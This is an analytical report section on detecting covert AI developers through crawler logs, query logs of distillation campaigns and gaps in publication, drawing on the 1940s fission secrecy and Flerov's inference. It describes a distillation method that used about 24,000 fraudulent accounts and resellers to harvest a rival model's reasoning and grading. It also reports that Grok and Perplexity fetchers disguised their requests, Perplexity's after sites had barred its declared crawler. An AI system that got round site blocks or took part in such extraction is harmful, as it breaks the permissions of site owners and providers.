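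## Web crawler traffic and mass querying of rival models

A developer can gather data without a supplier by copying web pages or collecting answers from a rival's model, but it has to send requests to other organisations' computers, which normally log them. Website owners and their network providers hold the crawling logs, and AI companies hold records of who has queried their models.

### What a crawler leaves in a server log

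When a crawler requests a page, the server usually records the time, the page, the network address that sent the request and whether the page was delivered. It also records the *user agent*, a name that the crawler's operator chooses. OpenAI collects training data under the name GPTBot, Anthropic uses ClaudeBot, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses Bytespider. A crawler might request a newspaper's whole archive at several pages a second, while a person might open three articles in ten minutes. The speed and number of requests can therefore show that a visitor is a program, but not who runs it.

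The name is weak evidence too, because anyone can put "Bytespider" in a request. PPC Land, a marketing news site, cites a database that has recorded 2,501 addresses under that name and lists another 1,492 as impostors. ByteDance publishes 2,560 addresses for the crawler, but the crawler also seems to use others, so a request from an unlisted address is not necessarily fake.

In *IP validation*, Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for websites, describes two ways it checks a crawler's identity. It can compare the crawler's IP address with a list the operator publishes, or look up the domain name registered for that address and check whether it belongs to the operator. A newer method, Web Bot Auth, works from any address. The web-hosting company Vercel explains that the operator signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with a matching public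 key.

These methods confirm the identity of operators that want websites to recognise them. Others can stay anonymous while crawling under a consistent name. In May 2024, a program called FriendlyCrawler made 0.2% of requests from a group of more than thirty AI and search crawlers, according to Cloudflare's *From Googlebot to GPTBot* (2025). A year later it had almost disappeared, and Cloudflare still did not know who owned it or what it was for.

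A network provider can notice a crawl that no single website would. Suppose a developer copies 10 billion pages in 100 days, spread evenly over 50 million websites. Each site receives two requests a day, which its owner probably wouldn't notice. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) states that more than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network, so Cloudflare might receive 20 million of these requests a day. It would still have to recognise them as one crawl, which is hard if they come from many addresses under different names.

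### Training, search or a user's question

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes AI companies' crawlers that collect training data from those that build a search index and those that fetch a page when a user asks a chatbot about it. OpenAI gives each of these a separate name. Google uses its main crawler, Googlebot, for both search and AI. A website can tell Google not to train on its pages, but Googlebot still visits to index them, so the site's log looks the same whether or not it has opted out of training.

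Cloudflare labels crawlers by purpose using industry sources and what the operators disclose, so the labels are largely the developers' own claims. Liu and colleagues point out that a website owner cannot verify that a company keeps pages fetched for search out of its training data. The labels could still be useful under the draft treaty described earlier, because a company allowed only to serve its existing models would have to explain why its training crawler was still running. The company might respond by renaming it a search crawler.

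TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports Cloudflare's measurements for that quarter, with September's figures still provisional. Training accounted for 48% of requests from verified AI crawlers, mixed purposes for 39%, search for 8% and responding to users' requests for 4%. The table lists the largest crawlers and the purpose Cloudflare assigns to each.

| Crawler | Operator | Purpose | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 |
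|---|---|---|---|---|
| Googlebot | Google | Mixed | 41.9% | 23.8% |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta | Training | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Training | 10.3% | 13.2% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Training | 12.2% | 8.1% |
| Bingbot | Microsoft | Mixed | 11.9% | 7.9% |
| Applebot | Apple | Search | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Training | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | Training | 3.0% | 4.1% |

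In October training's share was 43.6%, according to SEOmator's *AI Bot Traffic by Country* (2026).

Cloudflare benefits if publishers worry about training, because it sells tools for blocking crawlers and is promoting a market in which AI companies pay for content. Weiss and colleagues, writing for Cloudflare, report that the share of crawler requests made for training rose from 22% in spring 2025 to 52% in June 2026. But Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) put training at 79% of AI crawling in July 2025. The older breakdown has no category for mixed purposes, which probably explains most of the difference. An analyst who compared the two without noticing this would conclude that training had fallen sharply.

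Cloudflare also relabels past traffic. When TechnologyChecker requested the figures for August 2026 a second time, the share labelled as search had fallen from 16.5% to 8.4% because Cloudflare had reclassified some of that traffic as training. It was the second such revision in three months.

### Do surges in crawling precede new models?

In October 2024 ByteDance seemed to be preparing a new model. *TikTok's parent launched a web scraper that's gobbling up the world's online data* (Hays, 2024) reported measurements by Kasada, which sells protection against bots. Kasada found that ByteDance's crawler, Bytespider, had been released that April and was collecting data about 25 times as fast as GPTBot and about 3,000 times as fast as ClaudeBot. Its activity had spiked in each of the previous six weeks. A person familiar with ByteDance told Hays that the company was clearly working on a new language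 model. ByteDance released Doubao 1.5 Pro in January 2025, which would give the signal a lead time of about nine months, counted from Bytespider's release.

The details are less convincing. Website owners found Bytespider in their logs as early as 2018, and ByteDance launched a search engine in 2019 that needed a crawler. PPC Land therefore suggests that April 2024 marks a change in the crawler's behaviour. The change may have begun earlier, since British publishers were already complaining about Bytespider in December 2023. ByteDance told The Telegraph at the time that the crawler was for search.

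The size of the surge is also uncertain. Cloudflare's figures for May 2024 imply that Bytespider made about 8 times as many requests as GPTBot and 1.6 times as many as ClaudeBot. Kasada's ratio of Bytespider to ClaudeBot requests is more than a thousand times larger. The companies protect different websites and their figures cover different months, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the gap. Kasada also found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers ignored robots.txt, a file that site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages. Liu and colleagues tested this on their own sites and found that GPTBot and ClaudeBot obeyed the file, while Bytespider did not.

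Even an accurately measured surge would be hard to interpret, because companies like ByteDance release models often. If a developer releases a model every six months, every surge in its crawling, whatever the cause, will come less than six months before a release. A surge is evidence of a coming release only if releases tend to come sooner after surges than after ordinary months. The surge also would not have helped identify ByteDance as an AI developer, because the company already offered a chatbot.

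A verifier also could not treat a drop in a crawler's traffic as a sign that its owner had stopped training models. Between May 2024 and May 2025, Bytespider's requests fell by 85% and ClaudeBot's by 46%, yet their owners kept releasing models.

*Monthly AI Crawler Report* (Elbeyoglu, 2026) finds that ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, doubled its share of AI-bot traffic from 9.9% in May 2026 to 19.8% in June, then fell to 11.9% by August. Elbeyoglu, whose company sells tools for tracking bots, thinks Anthropic was collecting pages again in bulk. This could have been preparation for a new model or routine updating. Cloudflare also expanded its classification of bots in June, so part of the increase may come from a change in counting. Anthropic releases models so often that one surge is not enough to tell whether the crawling was for a new model.

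Analysts would also need the number of requests, because a crawler's share can rise when other crawlers slow down. Requests are only a rough guide to how much data a developer obtains. In September 2026, 38% of crawler requests were refused or failed with another error classed as a fault in the request.

### Developers without a visible crawler

Of the six developers compared in the discussion of licences, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have crawlers that Cloudflare links to training. Elbeyoglu's directory lists xAI only for fetching pages at a user's request and does not list DeepSeek. An analyst who searched for training crawlers would find four of the six. The search would also turn up companies such as Diffbot and Webz.io, which crawl the web to sell the data. If a frontier developer buys that data, the websites' logs record only the seller.

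Some developers rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes a large archive of web pages. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) includes its crawler, CCBot, among 63 user agents associated with AI because AI companies frequently use the archive. CCBot visits a website once, and any number of developers can then train on the copy. Only Common Crawl and the company that hosts its files could see who downloads them, and many downloads are for research unrelated to language models.

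A developer cannot always use the archive instead of running its own crawl. In October 2026, 452 of the 4,261 robots.txt files that Cloudflare examined barred CCBot from at least some pages. A developer that wanted those pages, or very recent ones, would have to get them elsewhere. A company or state with its own search engine may already have them.

Crawlers can also hide their identity. In December 2025 a researcher at DataDome, which sells bot detection, asked xAI's chatbot Grok to fetch one web page. The site received 16 requests from 12 addresses, according to PPC Land. None named xAI or Grok, and some appeared to come from an iPhone. Cloudflare had documented similar behaviour by Perplexity in August 2025, after websites barred Perplexity's declared crawler, according to *terms.txt* (2026). Both companies run services that answer users' questions from the web, so these cases do not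 show that either was collecting training data.

Nobody can count hidden crawling accurately. TollBit's *State of the Bots* estimated that in late 2024 unidentified programs copied almost as many pages from the average website as identified AI bots did. TollBit sells publishers a way to charge AI companies. Readers cannot tell from its estimate how many of the unidentified programs worked for AI developers.

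### Distillation, as the copied developer sees it

A developer that trains on a rival model's answers has to query that model. A single query reveals little, since asking for a careful analysis of some data is normal. Thousands of accounts that send variations of the same request, are active at the same hours and share payment methods are much more suspicious.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using such networks to train their own models on Claude's outputs. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. A busy programmer could reach that number in ordinary work. Anthropic could see the suspicious pattern only when it looked at many accounts together.

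| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Evidence Anthropic cites for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | Request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, computer vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
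| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools | Metadata, infrastructure and the company's public product plans |

Anthropic says that it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. If so, a rival used its own logs to detect a model under development, which no one has clearly done with crawler traffic. Anthropic did not name the model or give the dates, so outsiders cannot calculate the lead time. Anthropic also says that when it released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

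Anthropic's post includes no replies from the three companies and no logs that outsiders could check. Anthropic also competes with them, and it cites the campaigns to argue for chip export controls that it already supported. In Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation within a long debate about what separates fraud from standard industry practice. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, but objects here to the fraudulent accounts and to rivals taking its models' capabilities.

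Some of the traffic may also have come from engineers using Claude for their daily work. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, so these engineers would have needed the same kind of resellers and irregular accounts. Coding tools send many requests for each task, and 500 engineers each generating 200 requests a day would reach 13 million in 130 days. They might also switch quickly to a new Claude model, so the change within 24 hours is weaker evidence than it first appears.

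Other details fit this explanation less well. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a marking scheme, in effect using it as a reward model for training. It also says that DeepSeek asked Claude, on a large scale, to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is of little use to someone building a product. The accusation that employees of these companies used Claude for training seems plausible, but the share of the 16 million exchanges that went into training is much less certain.

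Anthropic also claims that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The number of exchanges is not enough to confirm this or rule it out. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), they would total 300 million tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, about 50,000 times as many. The exchanges could still have mattered, because good examples of reasoning are far more useful in fine-tuning than the same amount of ordinary web text. To measure their effect, outsiders would need to compare models trained with and without them.

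All three companies were already well known, and Anthropic used their public profiles and product plans to identify them, which it could not do with a covert laboratory. Anthropic might detect such a laboratory distilling Claude and close the accounts without learning who ran them. Resellers make identification harder. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers.

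A developer whose model is being copied also sees only its own traffic. A laboratory that split its queries among four companies would look like a smaller user to each, unless the companies compared records. If the laboratory ran an open model on its own computers, nobody outside it would have a log of the queries.

### Who could obtain the logs

Cloudflare's *AI Insights* page publicly charts total traffic by crawler and purpose, and analysts can download the figures by operator, but the underlying logs are private. When it expanded the service, Cloudflare (2025) said that the data still focused on verified bots, and its *Verified Bots Policy* requires a bot to make more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains. The public figures therefore best cover the crawlers that are already easiest to find.

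An intelligence analyst may be able to get more, because a government can ask companies in its jurisdiction for their logs and may have the legal power to compel them. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and relevant authorities. Cloudflare, OpenAI and Anthropic are all American, which gives US agencies an advantage over those of other countries. But query logs contain customers' private conversations and confidential documents, so a demand for all of them would expose many people unconnected with the investigation.

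A treaty verifier would find the same records harder to use. If an American company accused a Chinese developer, China could reply that the company had edited the log or blamed the wrong customer of a reseller. To check a claim about crawling, a verifier could look for matching entries in the logs of unrelated websites in several countries. A signed request would be stronger evidence, because a website cannot forge the signature without the crawler operator's secret key. But in 2025 Cloudflare found that the leading AI crawlers had not yet adopted such signatures, and a developer that wanted to hide would have no reason to sign its requests.

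Query logs have no such independent copies. States could agree that AI companies must keep them for a fixed period and let inspectors search them for large groups of linked accounts. The inspectors could begin with the number of accounts and requests, and read the prompts only if those figures looked suspicious. They could also check the accusation against records that the AI company does not control. For example, if hundreds of accounts had paid with the same card, the issuing bank would have a record of the cardholder.

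## Silence and gaps in publication

Server logs and query records belong to private companies, but anyone can see what researchers publish and notice when they stop. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Linda Hall Library repeats the popular story that Stalin promptly set up a bomb programme in response, but other accounts suggest that the letter mattered much less.

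### How physicists stopped publishing on fission

According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard proposed in 1935, when there was still little to hide, that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to each other. Leading British physicists thought his idea for a chain reaction was unworkable, and scientific secrecy was alien to them. In January 1939 Szilard learned in New York that other scientists had split the uranium nucleus, and he raised the question of secrecy again with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!"

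At about this time Szilard himself concluded from a rival's secrecy that the rival was working on fission. The evidence was a telegram from Paris, opened by mistake by a secretary, in which the French physicist Frédéric Joliot's experiments were described as secret. Szilard was right about Joliot, but the telegram was poor evidence. Joliot began his fission experiments only in late January, after the telegram's addressee had left Paris, and Weart cannot tell what the telegram referred to.

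On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that if fission released neutrons, a chain reaction and a very dangerous bomb might be possible. He said he might later send a cable about holding back publications. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and the French team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March it published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

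Szilard had meanwhile persuaded Fermi to delay similar papers. At the end of March, Szilard's friends cabled Paris to ask Joliot to do the same, and within days they had most of the support they needed. Two leading British physicists backed the plan, Niels Bohr agreed to go along, a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to cooperate, and the editor of the *Physical Review* was helping to reach anyone else working on the subject.

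Joliot replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work. That work concerned a different, harmless kind of neutron, but a press release had wrongly presented it as the same discovery. Szilard explained this, but Joliot still chose to publish. His team doubted that everyone would keep such a pact, and worried about losing credit and funding for nuclear power research. The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, gives a simpler reason, that Joliot refused apparently because of one letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

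The next French paper, published on 22 April, estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons. It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government, and in Germany, scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. At this stage, open publication did far more than silence to set off rival programmes.

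When war broke out in September 1939, French, German and British scientists began to withhold fission research. American scientists kept publishing for most of another year. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, reported that they had made neptunium, the first step towards plutonium, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was by then asking journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. His committee circulated the papers by post and told the editors which to hold back. Within a few weeks of his first letters, the committee controlled everything that American journals printed on fission. The scheme was voluntary, and the physicists ran it without the government.

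Their silence protected at least one valuable result. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and he reluctantly agreed to keep the measurement secret. German scientists later measured the absorption incorrectly and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of. Keeping Fermi's measurement secret probably helped the Americans more than concealing that they had secrets would have.

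### What the silence could show

An outsider who noticed the gap in 1940 would have learned almost nothing about the size of the American project. When Breit's committee started work, the army and navy had transferred $6,000 for materials. By November 1941 the government had approved uranium projects worth about $300,000, while the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which worked on radar, had a budget of several million. The physicists stopped publishing well before there was a large programme, because they feared what the subject might lead to.

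Censorship also only partly explains the missing papers. Smyth writes that war work soon absorbed most American physicists, after which hardly any papers reached the committee. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes a list of 18 withheld letters and articles that the editor of the *Physical Review* sent for publication in 1946, including two from early 1941 on the discovery of plutonium. The list may be incomplete, but it is short compared with the overall drop in American physics papers.

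Time (1942) reported that drop a few weeks after Flerov wrote to Stalin. The American Physical Society's Baltimore meeting had only 50 papers instead of the usual 150 or more. Technical journals were up to 50% thinner, and nearly three quarters of physicists were working on military problems, up from a quarter a year earlier. Time called the shortage of scientific news the biggest scientific news of the year. Any subscriber could read about the silence Flerov had noticed, so it was not a secret.

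The report also makes his inference look weaker. If researchers working on radar, explosives and rubber had all stopped publishing, nuclear physicists would probably have stopped too, whether or not anyone was building a bomb. Time even offered an innocent explanation, reporting that exploration of the atom had stopped and quoting a physicist at the electrical company Westinghouse who said the only cyclotrons (particle accelerators) still running were making materials for medical research. The same article mentioned FBI agents loitering around the University of Chicago, where Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor that December. But it also described armed guards at several other laboratories, so a reader could not have picked out the one with the reactor.

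Timing would have been better evidence. Fission papers largely disappeared from American journals in the summer of 1940, a year and a half before the United States entered the war, when three quarters of its physicists still had civilian work. A general move into war work doesn't easily explain a gap in one subject while neighbouring subjects carried on as usual. Readers of the neptunium paper would also have expected somebody to look for the next element, but for about five years nobody published anything about finding it.

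### How much Flerov's letter changed

Flerov had reason to watch this subject closely, because he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, he wrote to his former chief, Igor Kurchatov, early in 1942 with pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When Kurchatov did not answer, Flerov wrote to Stalin. The museum says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter.

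Flerov could infer from the journals that a secret project probably existed, but not what the British had concluded about a bomb or whether they had decided to build one. Soviet intelligence already knew both. A spy in London reported in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Moscow also obtained the Maud Report, in which a committee of scientists told the British government that a bomb was feasible. The source was almost certainly John Cairncross, one of the Soviet agents recruited at Cambridge, according to a review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books.

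Another Soviet scientist had asked for a military programme fourteen months before Flerov. Maslov (1941) did so in February 1941, in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*. He relied on published research, most of it foreign, which showed that a chain reaction might be possible, whereas Flerov argued from the absence of such papers.

Historians mostly credit spies for the Kremlin's new interest in nuclear science. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, attributes it to intelligence reports received after the German invasion of June 1941. Another review of Holloway's book, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, says that Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, first drew Stalin's attention to the Anglo-American plans in early 1942. But according to the archive summary of a later letter from Kurchatov to Beria, the scientists and the intelligence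 reports together prodded Stalin into starting work.

The order of 28 September 1942, reproduced in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942), officially began the project, but at first Stalin wanted to know only whether a bomb was feasible. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet atomic industry* notes that he made it a high priority after the Americans had destroyed Hiroshima. So even if the letter did reach him, it was one of several prompts for a project that began small.

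The gap in the journals could also have served as a partly independent check on the spies' reports, since the person who noticed it knew nothing of those reports. Beria suspected in 1941 that the reports of British and American research were a ploy to lure the Soviet Union into a costly dead end, according to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*. British intelligence might have planted a document on a Soviet agent, but it could hardly have made American physicists stop publishing for two years to support the lie. There is little sign that anyone used the gap as a check. Soviet officials consulted several scientists before the decision but did not tell them about the intelligence.

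### Measuring a gap

Flerov judged by eye that the journals had gone quiet. An analyst today can count. If a group's papers appear independently of each other at a steady average rate, the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is

P(no papers) = e<sup>−λ</sup>

where λ is the number expected in that period. A group that normally posts 24 papers a year would post 12 in six months. The chance that it would post none, if nothing had changed, is e<sup>−12</sup>, or about 1 in 163,000.

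Smaller groups are much harder to read.

| Papers in a normal year | Expected in six months | Chance of none in six months | Silence needed before the chance falls below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 | 0.0006% | 10 weeks |
| 12 | 6 | 0.2% | 5 months |
| 4 | 2 | 14% | 14 months |
| 2 | 1 | 37% | 28 months |

An analyst who watched 2,000 groups of the size in the third row would find about 270 silent in any six-month period by chance. A new company has no normal publication rate to compare with, since it may have published nothing before it went quiet.

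The formula also understates the chance of a silence when papers come in batches. Researchers often post several at once around a conference deadline. If the 24 papers a year normally arrive in six batches of four, the expected number of batches in six months is three, and the chance of seeing none is e<sup>−3</sup>, about 5%, or roughly 8,000 times the first answer. Comparing the silence with the same months in earlier years would help, because conference deadlines recur.

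The date of a gap can also mislead, because a group's papers can keep appearing for many months after it turns to secret work. Time magazine noted that much of what journals printed in 1942 described research finished a year earlier. AI researchers often post their papers online before journal review, which shortens the delay but does not remove it.

Even a very small probability is evidence only that something has changed. The group may have moved to a covert programme, lost its funding or started building a product. To choose between these explanations, the analyst needs to know how often each kind of organisation goes quiet. If, for example, 90% of covert programmes and 60% of ordinary commercial laboratories do so, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. If the analyst had put the chance of a covert programme at 10%, the silence would raise it to 14%. In the earlier example, where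 10 of 2,000 organisations had covert programmes, it would raise the chance from 0.5% to 0.75%.

The two calculations are easy to confuse because 1 in 163,000 is such a small probability. That figure is overwhelming evidence of a change, but it doesn't show what the change was, since a laboratory that closed down would produce exactly the same figure.

At the same rates, continued publication is stronger evidence than silence. Only 10% of covert programmes would keep publishing, compared with 40% of ordinary laboratories, so the likelihood ratio is 0.25 and an even chance of a covert programme would fall to 20%. This applies only if the papers are on the relevant subject. The American Chemical Society still met in 1942, but its members largely discussed the history of chemistry.

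Silence on one subject might distinguish covert programmes better than total silence. For example, the members of a university group might all suddenly stop writing about training very large models while the group keeps posting papers on medical images. If half of covert programmes and 5% of ordinary groups showed this pattern, its likelihood ratio would be 10. Nobody has measured either rate, and researchers do change topics when a field becomes too expensive for a university. The analyst would therefore want to check whether similar groups elsewhere dropped the topic at the same time.

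Evidence from missing papers also overlaps heavily with evidence from hiring. Researchers who leave a university for a company usually publish less, whatever the company works on, so an analyst who has already counted a dozen departures learns little more from the drop in those researchers' publications. Rudolf Peierls partly avoided this problem by using lecture lists, which showed him where physicists were even when they published nothing.

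### Silence among AI developers

The false-alarm rate of 60% is invented, but commercial AI laboratories have clearly become less open. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, partly by imposing a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. DeepMind was already well known and had no need to hide its existence, and the reported aim was to keep a lead over competitors.

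Such an embargo could by itself produce the gap in the example. If it covered everything a group wrote, a group that used to post 24 papers a year would post none for six months and then return to its old rate, with each paper appearing six months later than it otherwise would have. An analyst who issued a warning at the end of the sixth month would see the papers resume almost immediately. Waiting a little longer before drawing a conclusion does no harm unless the danger is urgent.

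Disclosure about finished models has fallen as well. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, scores developers out of 100 on how much they reveal. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from questions and companies added to the index in 2025. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford's AI Index, a separate annual survey, found that most notable models of 2024 were released without their training code.

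These figures don't measure how many papers a developer publishes, since it can publish every week on safety or biology and still refuse to say how much computing its main model took. A low transparency score is almost useless for identifying developers, because companies are scored only once they have a well-known model. It matters more when judging the scale of a known programme, since companies were particularly secretive about their training data and computing.

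Silence becomes weaker evidence of a covert programme as more ordinary laboratories stop publishing. If 90% of covert programmes stop publishing, the likelihood ratio is 4.5 when 20% of ordinary laboratories also stop, 1.5 when 60% do, and about 1.06 when 85% do. Silence is probably still stronger evidence at universities, where careers depend on publication and a productive professor has fewer ordinary reasons to stop.

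Silence from Chinese developers is harder to interpret because several have released their models openly, and DeepSeek has also published long technical papers. If a company like that stopped, the change would be easy to notice, but the reason could easily be commercial. In September 2025 Alibaba did not offer its largest model, Qwen3-Max, for download, though it continued to give away smaller ones. A company that charges for access to its best model has an obvious reason not to let rivals run it for free. Releasing a model is also different from publishing research, since a developer can let anyone download a model without explaining how it was trained.

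### CSET's plan to monitor Chinese research

In 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University proposed monitoring what Chinese scientists do publish. Its report *China's Advanced AI Research* identified 30 Chinese institutions working on possible routes to general AI, including machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. It described a pilot programme to track their progress through open sources and give timely alerts.

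CSET has continued to study the subject and in 2025 published a report on Wuhan as a centre for alternative routes to general AI. It is unclear whether the pilot grew into a regular service that issued alerts. Without a record of alerts, nobody can calculate how often such monitoring would be right.

Monitoring publications has a sound basis, since published papers have helped to expose undeclared nuclear work. Its weakness is that an institution can stop publishing once its work becomes sensitive. But a monitor that had followed the same 30 institutions for years would know how much each normally published and on what topics, and could measure a gap against that record. It would also know the researchers' names, and could check whether all of them had stopped publishing or only those working on one method.

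A fixed list would miss companies founded later. CSET chose institutions partly by their research approach, so the list might also have left out a developer that was simply making ordinary language models larger.

### Papers written by an unreleased model

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released, The Next Web reported. The announcement made public the model's existence and the kind of work OpenAI said it could do before people could use it.

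Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument, so even a mathematician who distrusts OpenAI can confirm that those proofs are correct. Checking a proof does not reveal who or what wrote it, how much people helped, or how many attempts failed. A weaker model might need ten thousand tries to find a proof that a very capable one could find on its first. The manuscripts are therefore good evidence of what OpenAI's system could produce with the effort it spent, but not of the model's size.

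OpenAI identified itself, which a covert developer would not do. But a covert developer's staff might publish some of its model's results under their own names. A small group of mathematicians that normally wrote 4 papers a year might then write 40. The Poisson formula would again rule out chance but not identify the cause, because the group could have used a model that anyone can buy. The papers would point to a hidden model only if they solved problems that the best public models could not, which an analyst could test by giving those models the same problems.

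## How visible new developers were before their first major models

The earlier examples used invented hit rates and false-alarm rates. Developers that have since become well known provide a rough check against real events. DeepSeek, Elon Musk's company xAI, the French start-up Mistral and the Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi all built large models from 2023 onwards. Each left traces that outsiders could have seen before its first major model.

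### Choosing the first major model

Lead time depends on which model counts as a developer's first major one. Here, it is the first to score no more than 14 points below the best model available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, produces the ECI by combining results from more than 50 tests into a single score. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

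By this rule, Mistral's first major model was Mixtral 8x7B, in December 2023. Its earlier Mistral 7B fell short of the threshold by less than half a point. DeepSeek followed with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024, and xAI with Grok-2 in August 2024, although the only score for Grok-2 is for a version from December 2024. Epoch AI lists four Xiaomi models but has not scored any of them, so the table gives Xiaomi's lead times to the earliest of the four. The numbers in brackets are lead times in months.

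| | DeepSeek | xAI | Mistral | Xiaomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company formed | May 2023 (12) | March 2023 (17) | April 2023 (7) | 2010 |
| Notable hire | None from abroad | DeepMind researcher, reported February 2023 (18) | Founders from DeepMind and Meta, June 2023 (6) | DeepSeek researcher, reported December 2024 (12) |
| Capital raise | None | First Form D, December 2023 (8) | €105 million, June 2023 (6) | $5.5 billion, March 2025, largely for cars (9) |
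| Chips | 10,000, reported by mid-2023 (11) | About 10,000, reported April 2023 (16) | Rented, disclosed September 2023 (2) | About 10,000, reported December 2024 (12) |
| First paper on its own large models | January 2024 (4) | None | October 2023 (2) | May 2025 (7) |
| Earlier, weaker model | DeepSeek Coder, November 2023 (6) | Grok-1, November 2023 (9) | Mistral 7B, September 2023 (2) | MiMo-7B, April 2025 (8) |
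| First major model | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | Grok-2, August 2024 | Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023 | Unscored: MiMo-V2-Flash, December 2025 |
| Points behind the leader | 3.1 | 5.8 | 8.0 | Unknown |

The rule is easier to meet for models released before September 2024, because the best score had hardly risen since GPT-4. DeepSeek-V2 scored 1.4 points less than the original GPT-4, then 14 months old. If the rule required a model to match the best score from a year earlier, DeepSeek-V2 would narrowly fail, and DeepSeek's date would move to December 2024, when it released DeepSeek-V3.

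The dates used for the first major models could also be too late. In November 2023 DeepSeek released a general model with 67 billion parameters and xAI released Grok-1. Epoch AI has scored neither, but DeepSeek reported that its model beat Llama 2, and xAI reported that Grok-1 beat GPT-3.5. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 both scored slightly above the qualifying mark of 111.8. If the November releases were counted as the first major models, DeepSeek's lead times would be five months shorter and xAI's nine months shorter. The earliest trace of each of the three start-ups would then have appeared only seven or eight months before its first major model.

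### What the public could know about DeepSeek

The project that became DeepSeek was public 13 months before DeepSeek-V2. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, ran High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used machine learning to trade. On 11 April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would develop a large model. The next month, in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), Liang said he had created a new company, DeepSeek, because this work had no direct connection with finance. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) also dates the company's founding to May 2023.

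High-Flyer funded DeepSeek entirely. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of a second interview from July 2024, puts the fund's last valuation at $8 billion and reports that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money. Liang told the interviewer that the problem had never been money but was the American ban on exports of advanced chips. A search for funding rounds any time before DeepSeek-V2 would have found nothing.

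Watching for researchers leaving American laboratories would not have helped either. Liang said that nobody on the DeepSeek-V2 team had returned to China from overseas, and that most of his staff were recent graduates or doctoral students. He may have had patriotic reasons to stress this, but the study of DeepSeek's authors described earlier largely supports his account.

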